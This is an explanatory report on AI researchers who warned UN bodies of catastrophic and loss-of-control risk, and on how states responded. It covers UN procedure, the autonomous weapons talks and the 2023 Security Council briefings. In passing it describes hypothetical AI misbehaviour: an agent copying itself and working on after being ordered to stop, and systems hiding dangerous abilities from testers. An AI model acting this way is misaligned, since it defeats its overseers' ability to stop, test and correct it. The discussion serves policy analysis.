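# AI researchers who warned UN bodies of catastrophic risk, and what came of it

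## How can a scientist's warning reach a UN text?

The 193 member states of the United Nations write its formal decisions. Scientists have long advised it on subjects such as nuclear weapons, disease and the climate. Since the mid-2010s, some AI researchers and some founders and heads of AI companies have warned UN bodies that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. Some spoke to the Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for international peace and security. Others spoke to the General Assembly, where every state has one vote, or at disarmament meetings in Geneva, or joined expert bodies that the UN had set up for AI. It is hard to establish whether any of this changed what states wrote, because many governments and advisers try to influence a UN text at the same time and the finished text does not show who contributed which line.

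The people who gave the warnings include both researchers and business figures. The researchers include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who received the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. The business figures include Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the company heads who briefed the Council in September 2026, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who invests in AI companies. The groups overlap, since Bengio is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he launched to work on safer AI. A founder knows the most capable systems from the inside but also has a product to sell and a stake in which rules governments choose, so a delegate has reason to weigh the same warning differently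 depending on who gives it.

### Three different claims

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or the collapse of vital systems. One example is the risk that a terrorist group could use an AI that does exactly what they ask to design a virus that kills ten million people.

Extinction risk, which many authors call existential risk, is the possibility that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The plainest version is that AI could leave no human alive. This is the narrowest of the claims and the one that scientists dispute most, and even ten million deaths would not confirm it.

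Loss of control means that AI systems act against human instructions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. The sentence "An AI agent could copy itself to other computers and keep working after its owners order it to stop" describes how something goes wrong but doesn't specify how bad the result would be, which might be no more than wasted electricity.

A government can accept one of these claims and reject the others, but speakers often combine them. For example, when the United Nations (2026) published its first scientific report on AI, Bengio said science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause "catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". Only the harm AI causes on its own involves a loss of control.

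Specialists have not settled what counts as loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) traces an older usage to Russell's work of 2019, in which a sufficiently capable system either remains under human control or does not, and failure is an existential risk. The paper treats loss of control as a matter of degree, so a chatbot that gets round one of its safety rules technically counts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, set a higher bar in 2025, when it required that systems be outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Under the 2026 edition's definition, regaining control must be "either extremely costly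 or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition but adds that even when control cannot be regained, the result need not be extinction or catastrophe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. An expert's warning and a UN resolution may therefore use "loss of control" in quite different senses.

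### Who gets heard, and who writes

A researcher needs an invitation to address the Security Council at a formal meeting. Rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure lets it invite UN staff or "other persons, whom it considers competent for the purpose", to supply information. In practice, the Council's presidency proposes these guests, whom diplomats call briefers. The presidency passes every month to the next member in English alphabetical order. Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019) notes that presidencies usually add events on subjects they consider important.

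Other Council members rarely object to a proposed briefer, but they can. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Rare rule 39 vote on inviting a briefer*, describe an October 2020 meeting on Syria at which Russia, then Council president, proposed José Bustani, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog. Six members opposed him, and he won three of the nine votes he needed. Sievers and Daws count only two earlier votes, in 1981 and 2018, that rejected a speaker whom a member had explicitly proposed under rule 39. The Russian representative then read out Bustani's intended remarks as part of his own national statement, which put them on the record despite the vote.

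People who brief the Security Council can't vote or draft its documents, and neither can guests at an Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering that any Council member may call without the others' agreement. These meetings are named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who in 1992 invited his colleagues to the delegates' lounge to hear a priest from Bosnia.

In 2023 the Secretary-General, the UN's chief official, chose the members of his High-level Advisory Body on AI, who wrote their own reports to him but did not draft texts for states. Experts came closer to drafting for states at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Its Director-General appointed 24 experts who, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), produced a draft recommendation on the ethics of AI. All 193 member states later adopted the recommendation, which does not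 bind them.

States created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI directly, through the General Assembly. More than 2,600 people applied to join. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. He recommended 40 people, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The members write the Panel's reports. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, the UN does not review or approve the findings.

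In climate science, by contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers, so the summaries have official consent when they are published. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his bloc wanted a loose channel for guidance from governments, but richer countries opposed any such channel. The AI Panel can therefore publish findings that governments dislike, and governments can reject them without going back on anything they agreed to. Oweke also points out that four of the Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies, so membership does not guarantee independence from the industry.

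Researchers can also give their warnings at disarmament meetings. The chair, a diplomat, invites them to address the delegates, or a government or campaign group brings them along. The delegates write the conclusions. Some of these meetings are called a "group of governmental experts". The experts are the people governments send, many of them diplomats and officials.

Scientists can publish an open letter without an invitation. They choose every word, and the signatories are self-selected. But the letter has no standing in a negotiation until a delegate or official uses it.

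### From a first draft to an adopted text

Before a themed Council meeting, the presidency usually writes and circulates a concept note, a short paper that gives the background, lists questions for members and often names the briefers. The other members do not have to agree to it. Many such meetings end with speeches and no joint text. When the Council wants a resolution, a member known as the penholder normally writes the first draft. After negotiation, members can make their last comments during a "silence procedure", usually of 24 hours, before the text moves towards a vote.

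Only a member state or the General Assembly's president may table (formally submit) a draft in the Assembly, according to *Action Phase*, a United Nations guide for student simulations of the UN. Scientists cannot, but one way their ideas can get in is through sponsors, who sometimes base a resolution on an expert body's recommendations. Diplomats call the first full version of a text the zero draft. Delegations then propose additions and deletions, the chair puts square brackets around disputed words, and the sponsor or a facilitator (often an ambassador whom the Assembly's president has asked to run the talks) issues successive revisions.

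Grammatically, a resolution is one long sentence. The preamble gives the reasons for acting, in paragraphs that begin with words such as "Recalling" or "Noting". The operative paragraphs set out what the states decide, ask for or recommend, and each begins with a verb in the present tense. These verbs have a rough order of strength. According to the United Nations' *Drafting Resolutions*, "requests" is neutral, "calls upon" is stronger, "urges" is stronger still, and drafters rarely use "demands". A warning in the preamble may record that states see a danger without asking anyone to act on it.

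Small wording changes during the talks that set up the Scientific Panel limited what it can cover. The second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) used the words "non-military domain" in its opening paragraph only to describe an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The third revision, of 24 June 2025, limited the resolution itself to the non-military domain, and the fourth, of 17 July, extended that limit to the Panel's activities. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August. The Panel's remit today is the non-military domain, so a scientist who wants to warn about AI in weapons has to find another route.

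At the UN, consensus means adoption without a vote. States can voice reservations and still join a consensus, as long as none of them asks for a vote. Roughly 80 per cent of General Assembly resolutions pass this way, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. Because one delegation can break a consensus, each has something close to a veto over the wording, and sponsors give up contested words to keep the consensus. "Extinction" is an obvious word to cut. If the sponsors accept a vote instead, they can keep stronger language, because most questions need only a simple majority of the states that vote yes or no (important questions, such as those of peace and security, need two thirds). But governments that voted against the text will feel less obliged to act on it.

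The main kinds of text differ in who has to agree and in what follows for states.

| Text | Who has to agree | What it commits states to |
|---|---|---|
| Expert report | Its authors | Nothing |
| Chair's summary | The chair of the meeting | Nothing; it records the chair's account of the discussion |
| Presidential statement | All 15 Council members | A formal Council position, usually without the legal force of a resolution |
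| General Assembly resolution | A majority of those voting, or all states by consensus | A recommendation |
| Security Council resolution | At least nine Council members, with no permanent member against | Can bind every UN member |

Blunt statements about AI are easiest to publish in the texts that commit states to the least. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), an expert report, says that it does not represent the views of the UN or the official position of any government, and that the Panel's members agree with it broadly rather than on every point. The status of a Security Council presidential statement is less clear. Security Council Report counts it as a decision of the Council, and it needs the consent of all 15 members, while a resolution needs only nine votes. Yet according to the UN's own guide, only Council resolutions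 can be binding.

### Four checks for influence

A speech followed by a resolution on the same subject proves little about cause. Four questions help to tell influence from coincidence:

- Was the idea already in the draft before the expert spoke?
- Does the wording of the text match the expert's?
- Does a drafter or delegate credit the expert?
- Did the idea survive into the adopted text?

Timing is the first thing to check, because officials often invite experts who will say what the officials already think. The British ambassador circulated a concept note before the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 (Woodward, 2023, *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*). It stated that "many leading experts" had already warned that more general AI might "endanger humanity". Zeng and Clark spoke four days later, so their briefings cannot be the source of that line,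 though earlier public warnings by researchers may well be.

Wording shared by a scientist's warning and a UN text is stronger evidence of influence when it is unusual. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" appears in so many documents on AI that finding it in both a speech and a resolution shows nothing, but a shared proposal for a specific institution with specific powers is much harder to explain as chance. Delegates thank briefers out of courtesy, so a drafter who can say which paragraph came from whom is a far better witness, though not a disinterested one, since diplomats like to have science on their side. If the warning survives into the final text, its place and verb matter as much as the idea. An operative paragraph that "urges" governments to act counts for more than a preambular one that notes a concern.

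These checks can miss real influence. A briefing may persuade a delegation not to delete a sentence, which leaves no trace in the text, or one state may block wording that all the others had come to accept.

An invented case shows how the checks work. In March, a Professor Okoro tells the Security Council that AI systems may learn to hide dangerous abilities from their testers, and she asks governments to share their test results. A draft resolution in the General Assembly already has a paragraph on human oversight. In April, its facilitator issues a revision with a new operative paragraph that "calls upon" states to share the results of tests for "hidden abilities". Two delegations object, and the words go into square brackets. In June, the Assembly adopts by consensus a version that "encourages" states to exchange experience of testing. The facilitator later tells a reporter that the paragraph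 came from Okoro's briefing.

Okoro can't take credit for the paragraph on human oversight, which was in the text before she spoke. The paragraph on testing is new, and the facilitator credits her with it. Her phrase "hidden abilities" appeared in the April draft but was gone by June, and the version states adopted has a weaker verb and falls short of what she asked for. She brought testing into the negotiation, but the two delegations that objected had more say than she did over what remained of it. Without the facilitator's account, nothing in the adopted text would connect it with her.

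## What did AI researchers tell UN bodies before 2023?

AI researchers took two warnings to the UN in 2015. In April, Stuart Russell told a disarmament meeting in Geneva that weapons able to choose their own targets would become weapons of mass destruction. In October, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke to diplomats in New York about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual work. Governments were still working on a text about autonomous weapons in November 2026, but the New York talks led to no negotiation.

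### Russell's argument about autonomous weapons

The Geneva meeting was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that now has 128 member states. The members decide by consensus and add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. In November 2013 they agreed to discuss "lethal autonomous weapons systems", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups that wants a ban. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015), by the campaign's coordinator, counts 90 countries at the April 2015 meeting, where Russell spoke on the first afternoon.

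In his talk, Russell had to explain what autonomy means, judge whether anyone could build lethal autonomous weapons, and weigh the case for and against them. He later gave his own account of the talk (Russell, 2022). He used the same outline in *Remarks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which he presented to a committee of the Dutch parliament (Russell, 2019).

Russell began with autonomy because some delegates treated it as a mysterious property that might require self-awareness. He compared autonomous weapons to chess programs. People write and start a chess program, but the program picks the moves, often in positions nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon likewise picks its targets from what its sensors detect after launch, information the operator did not have beforehand.

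Russell then addressed how soon such weapons could be built. Campaigners and a group of Nobel peace laureates were saying 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most. He argued that all the parts already existed. Small drones could fly through narrow windows, the software in self-driving cars could track people on video, and video game programs could make tactical decisions. He added that a weapon is easier to build than a self-driving car, because a car must not make mistakes, whereas an army could accept a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time and send three of them.

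The central step in Russell's argument is that if no person has to approve each strike, attacks can grow "independently of the number of humans who are dispatching the weapons". An attacker who wants a million strikes no longer needs a great many people. The size of an attack then depends mainly on how many weapons the attacker can afford to buy and transport. Russell estimates that one container truck or cargo aircraft could carry about a million small armed drones, which would need two or three operators instead of two or three million.

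This is why Russell classes such swarms with weapons of mass destruction. He judges a weapon by how many people a small group could kill with it, whatever the size of each explosive charge. A weapon qualifies "if someone can type a command, press 'return,' and wipe out a million people". He thinks swarms would in some ways tempt an attacker more than nuclear weapons do. They would leave buildings intact, and an attacker could program them to kill only the members of one ethnic group, or only the men of a city. An attack could also grow from a hundred deaths to a hundred thousand by small steps, with no obvious line to cross.

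His figure of a million drones is an estimate of how many would fit in a container, and he calls the scenario speculative. How many would reach their targets depends on range, weather and defences. He accepts some of these limits in a *Nature* article quoted in Elektor's *Killer Robots*, where he argues that range, speed and payload will limit these weapons more than any weakness in their AI.

Most of this warning concerns catastrophic risk without loss of control, because the drones kill the people they were sent to kill. But Russell also asked whether people who worry about the long-term controllability of AI should begin by arming it, according to a campaigner's eyewitness account in The New Atlantis (2015).

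### How delegations and colleagues answered

Russell recalls that his talk made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but not with the Americans and the British. He suspected that the Americans and the British wanted to keep their military superiority, but the reason they gave at CCW meetings was that automated targeting could be faster and more precise, and so spare civilians. Israel argued in 2015 that "prudent employment" of the weapons might even improve compliance with the laws of war.

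Russell replied that this assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones. If the weapons are cheap, more groups will use them, more often and against more kinds of target, so civilian deaths could rise even if each strike is more accurate. This is a good answer to the claim that accuracy alone protects civilians, though it depends on his prediction that the weapons will spread.

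Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, spoke on the same panel. He agreed that the weapons carried serious risks and that a person should stay involved, as a moral agent and as a "human fuse" in case something went wrong. But he preferred "rules of the road" between armed forces to a ban. The campaigner in The New Atlantis, who had argued with Scharre before, objected that talks on such rules might make the weapons legal.

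A few people in AI objected, telling Russell that they could not control how others used their inventions. He answered that doing nothing was a vote for continued development. Others in the debate feared that a treaty would hamper civilian research. Russell pointed to biology and chemistry, which both flourish even though treaties ban biological and chemical weapons.

Russell also disagreed with the campaigners' argument that nobody could be held responsible when a machine committed a war crime. He thought an operator who could have foreseen the illegal attack was guilty, and that if nobody could have foreseen it, the operator was negligent to launch the weapon. He also came to think that the campaign had made a strategic mistake by concentrating on accidental killings, such as a robot shooting a child who holds a toy gun. He wanted to appeal to governments' self-interest, as American biologists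 and chemists had done in the 1960s when they warned President Johnson that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread. President Nixon gave up the US programme in 1969.

After the Geneva meeting, Russell and others decided that presenting slides was not enough, and in July 2015 they published an open letter calling for a ban. In an early count, the Future of Life Institute (2015), which Tegmark helped to found, listed 2,981 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The number later rose to 4,667.

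Russell returned to the CCW in November 2017 with *Slaughterbots*, a short film funded by the same institute. In one storyline, the head of an arms company shows off a tiny drone that kills by itself. In the other, unknown attackers use swarms of them against the US Congress and university students. The film soon had millions of views. The Russian ambassador was angry and, as Russell tells it, asked why the meeting was discussing science fiction, since such weapons "cannot exist for another 25 or 30 years".

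Russell replied that a Turkish manufacturer had unveiled the Kargu drone earlier that year. A 2021 UN report described Kargus hunting down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Switzerland's defence department also built a device like the one in the film and, Russell says, confirmed that something so small could kill. These examples are good evidence against the ambassador's claim that the weapons were decades away, but neither was a swarm on the scale Russell had warned of.

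### What the CCW decided in November 2026

The talks became more formal at the end of 2016, when the CCW's members set up a group of governmental experts. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, none of which banned anything. One principle is that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

Russell and Tegmark looked for a compromise that year. At Tegmark's house in Boston, they and a small group of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons considered banning only the smallest ones. The ban would set a minimum weight and explosive payload, much as the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. It would rule out swarms of anti-personnel drones but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Russell thought this was better than nothing, but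 he disliked that governments would in effect be accepting that machines may decide whom to kill.

In 2023, the CCW's members told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to negotiate and conclude a treaty by the end of 2026, according to his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) instead describes his target as a deadline for starting negotiations, but Nakamitsu is the better authority. States missed the target on either account.

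The experts agreed on their elements in September 2026. On 29 October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW's members to negotiate an instrument, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Russell had predicted in 2022 that the diplomacy would move to the Assembly, where no single state can block a text. The committee instead returned the task to the CCW, where any one state can block an agreement.

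The CCW's review conference, held every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. The rival proposals were far apart, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞 based on the conference papers.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
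| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the CCW's 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| A further proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the CCW's 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | A text whose legal status remains open | Report to the CCW's 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that states could update a non-binding text more easily as technology changed. The seven countries answered that the experts should settle the remaining questions during negotiations instead of discussing them again. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president said some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the final mandate avoids it. The experts will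 now write the text by consensus and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

According to 日本時事新聞's account of the final document, the experts meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, their chair reports on progress to the CCW's members that November, and the deadline for the experts' report is 2028. The Russian regional site 72news.ru, citing the newspaper *Vzglyad*, was therefore wrong to report that the UN had put off discussion of AI weapons until 2028. States did postpone the decision on whether the rules will be binding.

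Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity. Tegmark complained that they had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". This is a little unfair, because the experts previously had to list elements and now have to write an instrument. But most countries wanted a binding agreement, and the consensus rule prevented one. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia for blocking formal negotiations, while activists also accused the United States.

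### The superintelligence talks in New York

Tegmark and Bostrom spoke at UN headquarters on 7 October 2015. (Some press reports say 14 October, the day Tegmark posted the video.) Georgia's mission to the UN organised the meeting with the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI). It was a side event, held alongside the UN's official business with no text to adopt, so no delegation had to accept or reject what the two men said.

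The event was mainly about national plans against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Georgia had been the first country to adopt such a plan with UNICRI's help and wanted to share its experience. The AI briefing came late, with Tegmark starting almost two hours into the recording and Bostrom about 20 minutes after him. *AI safety at the United Nations* (Tegmark, 2015) gives the subject as "how to avoid AI risk". Bostrom spoke about the dangers that AI and other future technologies pose to national and international security, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015). Gizmodo described the discussion as being about potential threats from superintelligence. Bostrom's book on that subject, published a year earlier, argued that a machine much more capable than people might be impossible to control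 and could end humanity.

Bostrom was concerned about a machine that nobody could control, but the hosts focused on people misusing machines. UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), its record of the event, does not mention superintelligence or name either speaker. It warns that terrorists might use autonomous systems to deliver chemical or biological materials. UNICRI's director, Cindy Smith, spoke of a duty to prevent "the deliberate misuse of new breakthroughs".

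UNICRI later set up a Centre on AI and Robotics, but the talks probably did not cause it. At most, they helped to publicise a plan that UNICRI already had. The record of the event refers to UNICRI's "new programme" on the security implications of AI and robotics, so work had begun before Tegmark and Bostrom appeared, and the programme may be why they were there. Slides by UNICRI (2016) list their talk among the institute's activities and describe the centre's purpose as giving policymakers better knowledge so that policies are "balanced".

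### Why only the weapons got a negotiating track

Russell did not start the weapons talks either. States had agreed to hold them 17 months before he spoke, so his case fails the timing check, one of the four checks for influence. The mandate hardly changed after his first appearance. UNODA records that states asked the experts "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area for 2015, and "to discuss further the questions" for 2016. Angela Kane, then the UN's outgoing disarmament chief, credited the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with putting the issue on the agenda.

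The most prominent phrase the researchers and diplomats share is "meaningful human control", the idea that a person should keep real authority over each use of force. Wareham reports that it had become the main common ground among states by May 2014. The researchers' open letter used the phrase a year later, so they probably took it from the talks.

Russell's more distinctive idea was scale, and something like it did reach a text. In the elements they agreed in September 2026, the experts ask states to limit the size, duration and area of operations, and the types of target. Russell may have influenced this, but the experts present the limits as a way to obey existing humanitarian law, and the Red Cross had been recommending limits on scale since 2021. The experts also left out a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would have covered his swarms directly. Russell's talks and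 film probably helped to persuade some delegates that the weapons were close, but the texts show little sign of it.

China's opening statement at the April 2015 weapons talks mentioned warnings by Russell and the physicist Stephen Hawking about superintelligent AI escaping control, according to The New Atlantis. Nothing came of it because the talks' mandate covered only lethal autonomous weapons. Those who wanted a ban on such weapons could propose a sixth protocol to a treaty that already had five, and could cite the 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in war. An organised campaign and several governments also supported a ban. The superintelligent AI that worried Tegmark and Bostrom did not exist in 2015, and they had no treaty to add to and no government proposing a rule.

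## What did Zeng Yi and Jack Clark tell the Security Council in 2023, and how did states answer?

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. Jack Clark asked its 15 members to develop ways of testing AI systems and did not mention extinction. Zeng Yi, who spoke after him, said that both near-term and long-term AI could cause human extinction and proposed a Council working group. Five members addressed extinction or loss of control in some form, but none took up the proposal for a working group.

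### What Guterres had already said

Before the Council met, Secretary-General Guterres told reporters at his press conference of 12 June 2023 (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*) that scientists and developers had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. Massoud (2023) connects the remark with a statement by hundreds of AI scientists and executives that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories asked governments to prioritize the problem but did not say how likely extinction was, so Guterres somewhat overstated their claim.

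Five weeks before Zeng and Clark briefed the Council, Guterres held a press conference on the harm that lies and hatred online were already doing. He said the world must take these warnings seriously but must not let them distract it from that harm. When a reporter asked for his own assessment, he said the central problem with AI was "the possible removal of human agency", and that he wanted to avoid creating "a monster that nobody will be able to control".

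Guterres said that the chief executive of OpenAI had recently joined other experts at a meeting of the UN's senior managers. He found it interesting that the people building AI were the first to ask for regulation, but said it was unclear what some of them meant by that.

In the Council he distinguished more carefully between his own opinions and other people's. According to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he said the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He himself mostly described more familiar dangers, such as terrorists using AI, cyberattacks on hospitals and other vital services, disinformation, and AI combined with nuclear weapons or biotechnology. But he also said governments would be failing future generations if they ignored the creators' warnings, and he counted AI among the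 long-term global risks that the UN exists to reduce.

Guterres also welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity to help govern AI. He named three existing bodies as models. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses research. Because these roles differ so much, he left open whether the new entity would have any authority. He wanted it to run "internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance", and he left the options to the Advisory Body he was about to convene.

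This proposal predated the briefing, so the briefers cannot take credit for it. Guterres told reporters in June that he would look favourably on an AI agency modelled on the atomic energy agency, though only member states could create one. He liked that agency's expertise and limited regulatory powers. The idea may have come partly from industry, since a reporter at the same press conference mentioned an OpenAI proposal to involve a UN agency. Guterres said only that people had discussed it "on different platforms".

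### Clark asked governments to test AI

According to Security Council Report, Britain called the July meeting during its Council presidency as part of a wider campaign on the challenges of fast-moving AI, which included plans for an AI safety summit that autumn. It wanted members to discuss what AI might mean for peace and security, and to promote its safe and responsible use.

Woodward asked members three guiding questions, on responsible development, the use of AI in the UN's own peace work, and the risk that AI could make conflicts worse. The British concept note mentioned the warning that future AI might endanger humanity, but none of the questions was about it, and delegations could answer all three without discussing extinction or loss of control.

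Clark, who briefed the Council by video, spoke mainly about who builds AI. He said that ten years earlier, researchers at the British company DeepMind had taught a system to play Space Invaders and Pong. The same techniques had since produced systems that beat military pilots in simulated air combat, steadied the plasma in fusion reactors and designed parts of computer chips. Private companies had the computers, data and money for this work, and he expected them to keep deciding how the technology developed unless governments built their own capacity.

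Clark gave two main reasons for concern. People could misuse AI, for example by using a system that helps with biology to design biological weapons. AI was also unpredictable because nobody understood how the systems worked, which he compared to building engines without understanding combustion. Users would find purposes the developers had not foreseen, and a system might show faults after release that nobody had noticed during development.

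People may still have control of an unpredictable system if engineers can correct a fault as soon as they find it. Clark did not say that AI might resist correction.

Clark called for AI systems to be tested. He asked members to think of AI as a kind of human labour that companies can sell at the speed of a computer and that grows cheaper and more capable every year. Soldiers and emergency workers are rigorously evaluated, he argued, and AI should be too. He said there were no standards or even best practices for testing the most capable systems for misuse, discrimination or safety, so companies knew far more about their products than governments did, and governments could not hold them to account.

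Clark also said that any approach to regulation would fail if it began with "grand policy ideas" and lacked good measurements. He spoke immediately after Guterres proposed a new UN entity. Clark didn't criticise the proposal, but by his reasoning such an entity would first need reliable tests.

*Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023), an Associated Press report published by ClickOrlando, mentions sceptics who think regulation would favour rich companies because smaller competitors could not afford to comply. That worry is reasonable for expensive rules in general, but Clark was asking governments to learn enough to check companies' claims, which would also reduce Anthropic's advantage. He did not discuss who would write the tests, or whether a government could stop the release of a system that failed them.

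### Zeng's two arguments about extinction

Much of what Zeng called his personal view was hopeful. He thought researchers had neglected the use of AI for biodiversity, climate action and peace. He said AI could identify disinformation and misunderstandings between countries, and defend computer networks. He also described a system he and his colleagues had built to find what UNESCO World Heritage Sites have in common.

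He was much less impressed by the intelligence of existing AI. He said it processes information and seems intelligent but has no real understanding, so people should never trust it to make decisions for them. He did not want governments to use it for life-and-death decisions or to automate negotiations with other countries. He also objected to chatbots using phrases such as "I think", because he saw no "I" in the model. He said every weapon that uses AI needed effective human control, which meant not giving operators more information than they can handle.

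Then he made the strongest claim of the meeting, that "both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of causing human extinction", and gave a different reason for each.

For near-term AI, the reason Zeng gave was that people have not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. AI that did so "would not even know what we mean by humans, death and life". He had given an example earlier, warning that AI in charge of negotiations might exploit deception and distrust and so create catastrophic risks.

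For long-term AI, Zeng's reason was that people have not given superintelligence "any practical reasons why it should protect humankind". He said finding a solution could take decades. His preliminary research suggested that people might need to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. He did not explain the connection, but he may have feared that a superintelligence would treat people as people treat weaker animals.

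Zeng denied that current AI is truly intelligent, yet he thought near-term AI could end humanity. The two views are consistent, because a thing can be dangerous without understanding anything, as a landmine is. Zeng saw the lack of understanding as part of the danger, since a system with no idea of what death means has no reason of its own to avoid causing it.

If near-term AI understands as little as Zeng said, it could still kill people without planning to, as a landmine does, but it is hard to see how it could kill everyone by itself while people were trying to stop it. Someone would have to connect it to something deadly, and the obvious candidate in his briefing is nuclear weapons. AI might deepen distrust between two nuclear powers until one of them attacked, or a government might let AI take part in a decision to launch. Zeng warned about AI in diplomacy and in nuclear decisions, but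 he did not combine them into a path to extinction. His near-term argument is a better case for catastrophic risk than for extinction, because even a nuclear war that killed an enormous number of people could leave survivors.

Zeng also said the risk existed "simply because" people had found no protection. But a lack of protection matters only if there is a serious threat, and he said little about how AI would turn human weaknesses into mass death.

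His long-term argument has a different gap, because a superintelligence with no reason to protect people might also have no reason to harm them. Writers such as Bostrom address this by arguing that a very capable system could harm people in pursuing almost any goal, for instance by taking resources they need, and that people might be unable to stop it. Zeng did not include these steps, and he gave no probability of extinction or date by which anyone might build a superintelligence. His more modest claim, that nobody knew how to make one protect people, did not depend on a forecast.

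Governments could keep people in charge of weapons and diplomacy immediately, but the problem of superintelligence might need decades of research. Zeng suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security to address both. He thought experts would work more flexibly and scientifically than the Council, agree more easily on technical questions, and help members make decisions. He did not say who would appoint the experts or what powers they would have.

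### How the press blurred the two briefings

Readers who relied on the press could easily miss the difference between Clark and Zeng. The Associated Press report that ClickOrlando carried led with Clark and mentioned Zeng's working group and his doubts about AI's understanding, but left out his claim about extinction. The South China Morning Post put China's warning about a runaway horse in its headline. Glenn (2023), in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*, included the extinction claim, but wrote that Zeng wanted near-term and long-term strategies against extinction "from superintelligence". Zeng had mentioned superintelligence only when he discussed the long term. Glenn's version omits the more unusual half of the claim, that much less capable AI could also end humanity.

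### What the fifteen members said

All 15 members spoke. The table is based on the verbatim record of the UN Security Council.

| Member | Extinction or loss of control | Other dangers it stressed | The Council as a forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | Mentioned warnings about civilisation, which it called "more alarmist" | Disinformation, cyberweapons, biological weapons | Saw a role for the Council |
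| Brazil | No | AI linked to weapons of mass destruction, autonomous weapons | Preferred the General Assembly |
| China | Loss of control | Misuse by terrorists, military dominance, unequal access | Suggested Council studies of AI in conflicts |
| Ecuador | Both: AI that might "destroy us", and the problem of alignment | Autonomous weapons, nuclear weapons, surveillance | Said the Council could not neglect the issue |
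| France | No | Cyberattacks, information warfare | No objection |
| Gabon | No | Terrorists, criminals, hackers | No objection |
| Ghana | Only loss of control over weapons | Autonomous weapons, disinformation | Wanted all UN members to develop the rules |
| Japan | Control, in general terms | Misuse by terrorists and by rulers | No objection |
| Malta | No | Cyberattacks, disinformation, autonomous weapons | Wanted the Council to anticipate threats |
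| Mozambique | Both, with a treaty if evidence emerged | Disinformation, fraud, recruitment by terrorists | No objection |
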